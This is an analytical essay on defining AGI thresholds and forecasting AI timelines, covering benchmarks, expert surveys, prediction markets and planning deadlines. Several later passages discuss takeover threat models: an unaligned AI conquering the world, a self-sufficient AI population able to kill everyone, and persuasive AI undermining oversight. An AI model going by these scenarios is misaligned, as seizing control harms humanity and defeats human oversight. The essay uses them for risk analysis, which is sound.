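Despite all this, a time-horizon threshold is clearly easier to date than "AGI". If two people agree on the tasks, the success rate, the set-up and the rules on cheating, their dates should fall within about a year of each other, and they can find out why the dates differ.

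### Levels, percentages and lists

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI by how well and how broadly it performs. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks that don't involve physical work. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Below these is "Emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, which is where the paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023.

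This specifies the humans to compare with, which most definitions leave open. But if an AI's abilities are uneven, its level can depend on how "most" is defined. An AI at the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks and below the median on the rest would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but not even a Competent AGI if it means two-thirds.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and others published in October 2025, replaces levels with a percentage. It takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and sets 100% at the level of a well-educated adult. This is the scale on which GPT-5 scored 57%. The published scores out of ten were:

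| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score depends heavily on the choice to weight the abilities equally. If we count only the first four, which are roughly what exams test, GPT-5 scores 90%. If storing memories gets half the weight, because a worker who forgets everything overnight isn't much use, the score falls to 32%. If we multiply the scores instead of adding them, so that every ability is essential, GPT-5 gets zero.

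The total is also a poor basis for a date. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But the scores for speed and for both kinds of long-term memory didn't change, so extending each ability's line separately gives no date for 100%. Neither extrapolation is a serious forecast, partly because developers are working hard on memory, but the contrast shows that the total can rise while the abilities that determine the final date don't improve.

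Marcus and Brundage drew up a test for a bet about the end of 2027. An AI passes if it can do eight of ten tasks, so the tasks don't need to be weighted. Several are fairly easy to check, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. But three require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel. An AI that can do the other seven still needs one of these, so the date it passes probably depends on somebody's opinion of a book, a screenplay or a discovery, even though the pass mark is exact. Judges might already disagree about whether OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations qualifies, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

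### When AI could manage without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed on Planned Obsolescence that forecasters try to date the arrival of a completely self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

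The threshold is far more demanding than AGI, and Cotra expects many people who say AGI is already here to find the forecast crazy. This counts in the threshold's favour, because anyone who thinks robots won't be running quartz mines and chip factories by 2036 plainly disagrees with Cotra about the world rather than about a definition.

Nobody can run the test. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and it is unclear how replaceable the few remaining people are. If that period lasted three years, observers could disagree about the date by up to three years.

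The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to give up:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

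The first two avoid a task-by-task comparison, because a company would weigh all of an AI's strengths and weaknesses together. The third is close to the broad definition of AGI, but with a stricter human standard, and has most of the same problems.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. That is presumably out of date, because in November Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

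What changed their minds most was METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. They extrapolated from this and other evidence in several ways:

- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that match the present speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May as well makes it later.
- A straight-line projection of AI's research taste, roughly its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
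- Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks points to late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

Several of these methods rely on data from a single company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The first method uses a model that, even on its most aggressive settings, had given the speed-up implied by METR's estimate less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why the model was wrong. Still, most of these methods leave out the further acceleration that better AI would bring, and including it would make the dates earlier.

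People inside the company can tell fairly well whether the Superhuman AI Researcher threshold has been met, because managers know what happens to the research when the AI is down for a day and when half the staff are on holiday. Outsiders would have to take the company's word about a choice it will never face. Employment figures wouldn't settle the question, because companies also keep and dismiss staff for legal and political reasons.

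OpenAI has already declared one such milestone. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't specify a success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's November figures, which show that its agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. By these figures, the intern exists if occasional success at a task lasting several days is enough, but not if it has to finish most half-day jobs by itself.

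### Precise thresholds that miss the point

A common objection is that an AI can pass a precise threshold without having the effects that made people care about the threshold. AI's time horizon on METR's tasks probably passed eight hours in early 2026, but AI couldn't then do a typical employee's day of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the graph while suggesting, or claiming outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

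METR rejects that reading. Its human times estimate how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who knows the code would often be faster. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a program can check, which most jobs don't. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in two kinds of work differed by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, and both doubled every four months, AI would reach the same horizon more than three years later in one than in the other.

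The November results covered some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between tests and real work. Naam finds that, for the same models at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on research inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. These figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if real work followed the same trend as the benchmarks, it would be about 20 months behind. The estimate is shaky because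 Naam infers the benchmark horizons from a different index, and some of the tasks that researchers hand to AI may be impossible for anyone.

The threshold is still useful if this gap stays the same. If real work always lagged the benchmark by 20 months, a planner could just add 20 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make any fixed correction fail. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

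The AI Futures Project had similar doubts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. The project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by tracking how fast the gain above 1 doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and reaching 9 times as fast would take four doublings. The speedup is closer to the effect that matters than the time horizon is, but it is harder to measure because programmers may overestimate it in their own reports.

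Thresholds defined by their consequences can also be wrong, usually because they come too late. Cotra chose self-sufficiency because AI would need it to kill everyone without destroying itself. But Cotra accepts that AI might take control while still depending on people for physical work, and warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before taking precautions.

Even an imperfect threshold lets a forecaster find out quickly about a mistake. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the forecast felt much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so if the November reports are right, the outcome is at the top of Cotra's January range. Someone who forecast "AGI by 2030" in January might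 not have been able to tell from the same results whether that forecast was doing well or badly.

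## What the choice of definition does to forecasts

The best evidence of how far wording can move an AGI forecast comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They randomly gave respondents one of two questions about when machines would overtake people at everything:

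- *High-level machine intelligence* arrives once machines working without help can beat human workers at every task, on both quality and cost.
- *Full automation of labour* arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

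This order is the wrong way round, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one big task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come first, or at the same time. The result is unlikely to be chance, because AI Impacts has found it every time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, put full automation about 120 years away.

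| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from different kinds of people answering each one. But no respondent answered both, so nobody contradicted themselves, and we don't know how many would have noticed the inconsistency if they had seen the questions together.

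### Why the gap might exist

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post by a former employee of AI Impacts, goes through the possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap, but only if many respondents expected a catastrophe and read the wording more closely than survey respondents usually do.

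Respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility, since "full automation of labour" sounds like something employers do. If so, they were predicting more than 50 years in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply but employers still hired people. That is less strange if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, organisations take decades to reorganise around a technology, though 69 years is long even by their standards.

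People might also think of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical. If so, they expect robotics to take another half-century after AI has mastered all mental work, even with help from that AI. Or they might think of a task as narrow and well specified, and an occupation as including responsibilities that nobody has written down. METR's software tasks differ from an ordinary working day in a similar way.

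The examples respondents considered first could also have affected their answers. Before the occupation question, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Before the task question, they considered four tasks from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and assembling Lego. They gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for any of the tasks. If people took the examples as typical of "everything", those who had just thought about surgeons would give a later date. The post suggests checking whether people who happened to get harder tasks also gave later dates for all tasks.

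The best guess in the post is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. This seems the most plausible explanation because it doesn't depend on a catastrophe or on careful reading.

The survey's forecasts also varied with wording that had nothing to do with the definition. Half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by stated years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. So some of the variation arises because people don't hold a consistent set of probabilities, which a better definition wouldn't fix.

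In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) finds that people report the task date far more often than the occupation date. The paper pools the two questions and gets a median of 2073. Pooling makes sense if both questions describe the same event and the difference in answers is noise, but if they describe different events, 2073 isn't the date of either one. The pooled median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

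These forecasts are now out of date. The task date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 respondents also gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals by about 2045, but OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* (2025) still listed the results as "coming soon".

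### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its survey from April and May 2026, which used a much more detailed definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

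The 2050 forecast and the earlier survey's 2047 came from different people using different definitions, so the later date doesn't show that experts have grown slightly more sceptical. The new definition is milder in some ways, since it leaves out physical work, requires only nine-tenths of the tasks and lets the AI cost more than a person. It is stricter in others, since it requires a product on sale and the agreement of a panel. When the institute asked the same panel twice about AI's impact by 2040, experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8.

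The condition also changes the date. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and an even chance of 2050 or earlier if it comes, make only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% at the point where the conditional chance is 62.5%, which is around 2057. (This combines medians of separate answers, so it is rough.)

### A question that people read in three ways

In 2025 the same panel considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

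But the institute hadn't asked for that chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which was what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how much this can matter. Suppose you give rapid progress a 23% chance. You think the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Then the chance that "rapid" wins the vote is

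0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The question as written is about the expected share of votes, which is 30% if you expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" when it is right and 15% when it is wrong. The same belief about AI therefore gives 23%, 36% or 30%, depending on which quantity is forecast.

At least one superforecaster who answered the question later admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected its report but defended the design, arguing that nobody could score the simpler question because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. That is a fair point, and titotal proposes asking forecasters for both their own belief and their prediction about the panel.

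People also differed over what the scenarios described, even though the descriptions ran to three and a half pages. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, thought even the slow scenario had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, partly because it includes household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes. One panelist thought existing technology could achieve the moderate scenario, except perhaps for the robots.

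### What a prediction platform has to do

Prediction platforms have to decide who was right, so they replace AGI with a proxy that somebody can check. Metaculus has two well-known questions, both of which require a single system to pass every test:

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like that of the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
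| Exams | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | An average of 90% on exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Other tests | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
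| Median forecast, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both Metaculus questions were still open at the time of these forecasts. Their medians differ by three years because they use different proxies for AGI. The requirement to assemble a model car may account for much of that gap, since it rules out an AI that could run a law firm but couldn't assemble the car.

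The median forecast for weakly general AI has also moved oddly. In June 2025 it was 7 February 2027. A year later, despite a great deal of progress in AI, it was 23 June 2028, and it then moved almost ten months earlier. One possible reason is that forecasters doubt anyone will run the tests. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, and AI companies have little to gain from testing their systems on an old Atari game. A late date for a proxy can therefore mean that forecasters expect AI to remain weak or that they expect nobody to test it.

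The median Metaculus forecast also puts the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counted from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, this order suggests that the "general AI" question no longer measures what its name describes.

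Another Metaculus question avoided the problem by asking whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved unambiguously as "no", but the result depended on OpenAI's public statements and provided little evidence about GPT-5 itself.

### Separating words from the world

A standard identity separates uncertainty about what a speaker means by "AGI" from uncertainty about AI itself. If T is the date and D the definition, then

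Var(T) = E[Var(T | D)] + Var(E[T | D])

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. E[Var(T | D)] is the average variance that remains once you know the definition, and Var(E[T | D]) measures how far apart the definitions' average dates are.

In an invented example, a speaker may mean any of three equally likely definitions of "AGI", with forecast dates centred on 2027, 2031 and 2041 and a standard deviation of 3 years each. The variance within each definition is 9. The overall average is 2033, and the three centres differ from it by −6, −2 and +8 years, so the variance between definitions is (36 + 4 + 64)/3, or 34.7. The total variance is 43.7, and 79% of it comes from the choice of definition. Asking the speaker which definition they mean would cut the standard deviation from 6.6 years to 3 without any research on AI.

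The definition's share of the variance depends on the other numbers. If the standard deviation within each definition were 10 years, the definition would account for only 26% of the variance. If the standard deviation stayed at 3 years but you were 80% sure that the speaker meant the middle definition, with 10% on each of the others, the share would be 56%.

The same identity can separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement between forecasters. To separate out the effect of definitions as well, researchers would have to ask the same people about several definitions, which AI Impacts didn't do with tasks and occupations.

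Forecasters can disagree widely even when they use the same definition. In November 2023 Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, compared their views in a dialogue called *AI Timelines*. They agreed on a single threshold, the point at which AI could automate 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, which means late 2027, 2036 and 2063. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. The standard deviation of their medians is 15 years, more than twice the total in the invented example.

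The definition did make the disagreement useful. The participants also described what they expected along the way, so a later reviewer of the dialogue could compare their forecasts with events. The reviewer found that AI had progressed substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024.

### What "AGI in two years" reports

Even when people agree on a definition of AGI, a timeline given as a single number can mean different things. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, guesses that most people mean the median, though its author first assumed they meant the average. One commenter usually thinks of the mode, the single most likely year, which tends to be earlier.

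Here is an invented forecast, with the later possibilities lumped together to keep the sums short:

| AGI arrives in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 30 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 18% | 17% | 10% |

The mode is two years. The median is four, because the cumulative probability passes 50% in year 4. The mean is about nine years, counting only the cases in which AGI arrives. So a person with these beliefs could truthfully say "two years", "four years" or "nine years".

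The ordinary mean includes the cases where AGI never arrives. If "never" counts as infinitely far away, even a 0.001% chance of it makes the mean infinite. If "never" has no date, the mean is undefined. The variance has the same problem, so it can be split into a part due to the definition and a part due to uncertainty about the world only for forecasts that assume AGI will arrive. The median is still a finite date unless the chance of "never" is at least half.

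When respondents to the 2023 survey wrote "never" or "infinity", AI Impacts entered 100,000,000 years, according to the preprint of the survey paper. Adamczewski reports that people asked when full automation of labour would have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of 784,000. Roughly 390 people got that version of the question, so three answers of "never" would be enough to produce that mean.

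The curves that AI Impacts fitted all rise to 100% eventually, so they can't represent the view that full automation may be impossible. Half the respondents also gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years ahead, so the 2116 date relies partly on extending their curves well past the dates they gave probabilities for.

### Making a forecast checkable

Compare "AGI by 2030" with this invented forecast, made on a stated day:

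*There is a 60% chance by the end of 2030, and an 80% chance by the end of 2040, that an AI on public sale will complete at least 90% of a fixed sample of 500 office tasks as well as a typical worker with a year's experience, without human help and for no more than the worker's wage. Three named auditors will run the test every December. There is a 5% chance that no AI will ever pass.*

The forecast specifies which tasks, which humans, what counts as matching them, and whether the AI must be on sale or only possible. The sample is fixed, so nobody can add harder tasks later. The auditors have a test date, which the *Montezuma's Revenge* question lacks. They will still have to judge what "as well as" means in borderline cases, but the forecaster has accepted their verdict in advance. The forecast also gives two dates and a chance of "never", in line with Adamczewski's advice to state at least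 two points on the distribution.

One result can't show that a 60% forecast was wrong. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster above scores 0.16 if an AI passes by the end of 2030 and 0.36 if none does. Judging the forecaster's skill requires the average score over many questions, preferably ones that resolve soon.

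In the same survey that produced the 2050 date, the institute's median expert predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability on METR's benchmark would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

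## Which dates matter for planning

Baumann asks how long it will take for AI to produce at least half of the world's output, and how long it will take to reach a steady state, in which the relative power of different agents and values no longer changes. The steady state may matter more to anyone who wants to affect the long run, since whoever holds power then will keep it.

A steady state could take three forms: one agent controls everything, humanity is extinct, or several powers have reached a balance that lasts. Baumann isn't certain that any of these will happen. Power might instead move in an endless cycle, though Baumann thinks this is less plausible.

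### How long power keeps shifting

Baumann thinks centuries or more could separate powerful AI from a steady state, especially in economic or political time. Some people treat Baumann's two questions as one, which Baumann says implicitly assumes that powerful AI will soon give a government, a company or the AI itself a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals, after which power would stop shifting.

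Baumann doesn't argue for this at any length. The best support is probably the definition of powerful AI as AI that does half the world's work. Thousands of competing companies and governments could own that AI between them, and reaching 50% wouldn't make any one of them dominant.

Centuries of economic time might pass in only a few calendar years. Baumann puts today's growth at about 3.5% a year, which multiplies output by 31 in a century. If output doubled every year, the same growth would take five years, and three centuries' worth would take 15. So someone could agree with Baumann and still expect power to settle within 15 years of powerful AI.

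The two views imply different times to act. If powerful AI quickly puts one agent in charge, people have to achieve their goals before then, and a charity that is still saving its money by then has probably wasted it. If power keeps shifting for centuries, the charity can save, recruit and learn, then spend once it understands the situation better. But early work is less likely to last over a long interval. A party that gains influence in 2027 would have to keep it through centuries of politics, and if power drifts more or less at random, little of that influence will be left at the end.

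Which view is right depends heavily on what Ajeya Cotra discusses in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*: how fast physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots, improves once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists who develop it. Cotra supposes that AI reaches this point in 2028 and compares three views of what happens next:

- In a fast takeoff, AI improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes. It then creates technologies that would have taken people centuries, within months, weeks or even days.
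- In a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate the physical production of chips and everything else it runs on. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of extinction risk expect no takeoff at all. Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it going at the old pace when it would otherwise have slowed down.

Suppose a country is six months ahead in AI. If physical technology advances by 200 years in each calendar year, that lead could amount to a century of weapons development, which would probably be decisive. If it advances by three years, the lead amounts to 18 months, and rivals can probably still defend themselves. People who agree on when AI will automate science can therefore still disagree about whether that date is a deadline.

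The wait for ordinary economic effects could also be long. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. A government planning for unemployment might therefore have years more to prepare than one planning for a sudden change in military power.

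### The point of no return

Even if AI does end up in control, the day it takes control may be the wrong deadline. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, an essay from October 2020, argues that the real deadline is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This could come years before familiar milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a four-year doubling of the world economy. Kokotajlo gives three examples:

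- A developer has a superhuman AI that it hasn't released, and nobody knows how to align it. Others will soon build and deploy their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The AI might take years to conquer the world, but nobody can stop it.
- Fairly weak AIs spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety techniques do. They make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down.
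- AI isn't very capable except at persuasion, but that is enough to make public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects won't take the risk seriously. Or the people worried about AI fall apart as a community.

In the last two cases, the point of no return comes before anything most definitions would count as AGI. Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how likely any of the three cases is, so the cases show only that a plan timed to finish just before AGI could be too late. He later added that someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider points of no return with other causes, such as nuclear war.

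In the LessWrong comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a reader objected that a point of no return depends on what you can use to intervene. Suppose you drop a 1 kg ball and can stop it only with a net that breaks if the ball's momentum exceeds 49 kg m/s. The ball reaches that momentum after five seconds, but with a net twice as strong, you would have ten. So you can't use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

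The reader also argued that influence disappears gradually. People lost some when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks didn't discover natural selection. A historian could say exactly when AI took over, but not when people lost the ability to prevent it. Kokotajlo had said in the essay that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago, but the reader thought this should have been the main point rather than an afterthought.

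Kokotajlo replied that the essay measures loss of influence against the influence people have now, so whatever they lost in 1960 doesn't count. The point of no return is when what little influence they have left "mostly dries up".

Dating when a group has "mostly" lost its influence raises the same problem as dating AGI, because the answer depends on the threshold. If the group's influence falls by 20% a year from December 2026, it will have lost half by early 2030 and nine-tenths by early 2037, and either could count as "mostly". The date also depends on the starting point. If the group uses the nine-tenths threshold but asks again in December 2031, it will get early 2042, because it is now measuring the loss against the smaller amount of influence it has left.

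The dispute matters less if influence disappears suddenly. If a single decision to release a model removed nearly all of it, the date would be the same under every reasonable threshold. It could still differ between groups, because an engineer at the company might be able to delay a release that voters could not.

People lose influence over a problem as time passes, but another reader observed that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that they will know more later. The best time to act may therefore be some time after their influence has started to fall.

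### Why Ord keeps the range wide

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date. Ord accepts that terms such as AGI are vague but thinks they can still guide plans. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Climbers can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, but they can decide to rope together before the mist gets thick.

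Ord gives two reasons for a wide range. The first is that informed people from different fields disagree by decades, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people are very unlikely to understand the question better. The second is that many experts have wide ranges themselves. In March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050.

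Some disagreement between experts comes from different definitions, and that disagreement is no reason to widen a forecast of one stated threshold. But Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil agreed on a threshold in 2023 and still gave medians 36 years apart, so Ord's argument doesn't depend on experts defining their terms differently. It is weaker against someone who has already taken the other experts' views into account. One commenter who had done so, and who expected full automation of AI research fairly soon, found that the argument made little difference to their forecast.

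Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he kept that median but couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are much earlier, but for different thresholds.

Ord warns against two ways of handling this uncertainty. One is to plan around whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord expects it to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be possible.

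Anyone who names a single year also risks being misunderstood. Most people hear "four years" as something like three to five, even if the speaker meant a median with a long tail. If the year passes without incident, listeners may dismiss the whole concern. Ord worries that this will happen to the "AI 2027" scenario, because many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction although its authors meant it as an illustration.

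### Three thresholds under one name

Ord wants a threshold that marks when plans need to have produced results. He gives three examples, which LessWrong commenters later argued about: when AI could take over if it were misaligned, when half of all people are permanently unemployable, and when technological progress has doubled in speed.

The commenter who put the ability to take over years after the other milestones doubted that AI research would already be extremely fast once half of all people were unemployable. The other half must still be employable for some reason, which might be robotics. But AI might also still be unable to think in all the ways people can, in which case it might not speed up research that much. AI might stay in this uneven state for several years. After the exchange, the commenter was less certain and would say only that a gap of years was plausible.

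The commenters also had to clarify what "unemployable" meant. Automating half of today's jobs is different from making half of people not worth employing, and one commenter thought half of existing jobs had probably been automated several times in history. Another asked which people Ord had in mind, since about a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in 2019. The same commenter asked whether an office worker who found a job in a village shop would count as unemployable.

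Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI* suggests that AI that can automate science might arrive before AI that makes lower-skilled workers unemployable, because automating science might not require matching people at certain kinds of movement and social interaction. Such AI could transform technology, or even cause human extinction, while everyone still had some skill worth paying for.

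The order matters for Ord's forecast too. His 2038 median is for AI that both could take over and is doubling the rate of progress, and he told Wiblin that it represents "the deadline for alignment". But alignment has to work by the time AI could take over, even if the rate of progress hasn't doubled by then. If the doubling comes three years later, Ord's date is three years too late as a deadline for alignment. If Kokotajlo is right about the point of no return, even the date at which AI could take over may be too late.

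### What a wide range means for one person

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, writing a book or rising through a government department. Such projects can grow in ways that short ones can't. For example, in 2009 Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that the project has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone.

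Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. More generally, if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that about half the time it will still be their best option after accounting for AI timelines.

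The 80% figure treats the book's effect as arriving all at once in the fifth year. If the benefit were instead spread evenly from year 5 to year 12, the year of Ord's median, and the chance that AI had already arrived rose steadily from 20% to 50% over that period, the book would keep about 65% of its value. Under a shorter forecast, with a 60% chance that AI arrives within five years, it would keep at most 40%.

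A later date for transformative AI also leaves more time for the world to change. By 2035, different companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and the American president will be someone elected after the next term. Ord therefore recommends being less willing to compromise one's values to please whoever is in charge now. Whether a project makes sense can also depend on the date. Ord told Wiblin that trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if timelines were two years, but could be the most important thing to do if they were ten.

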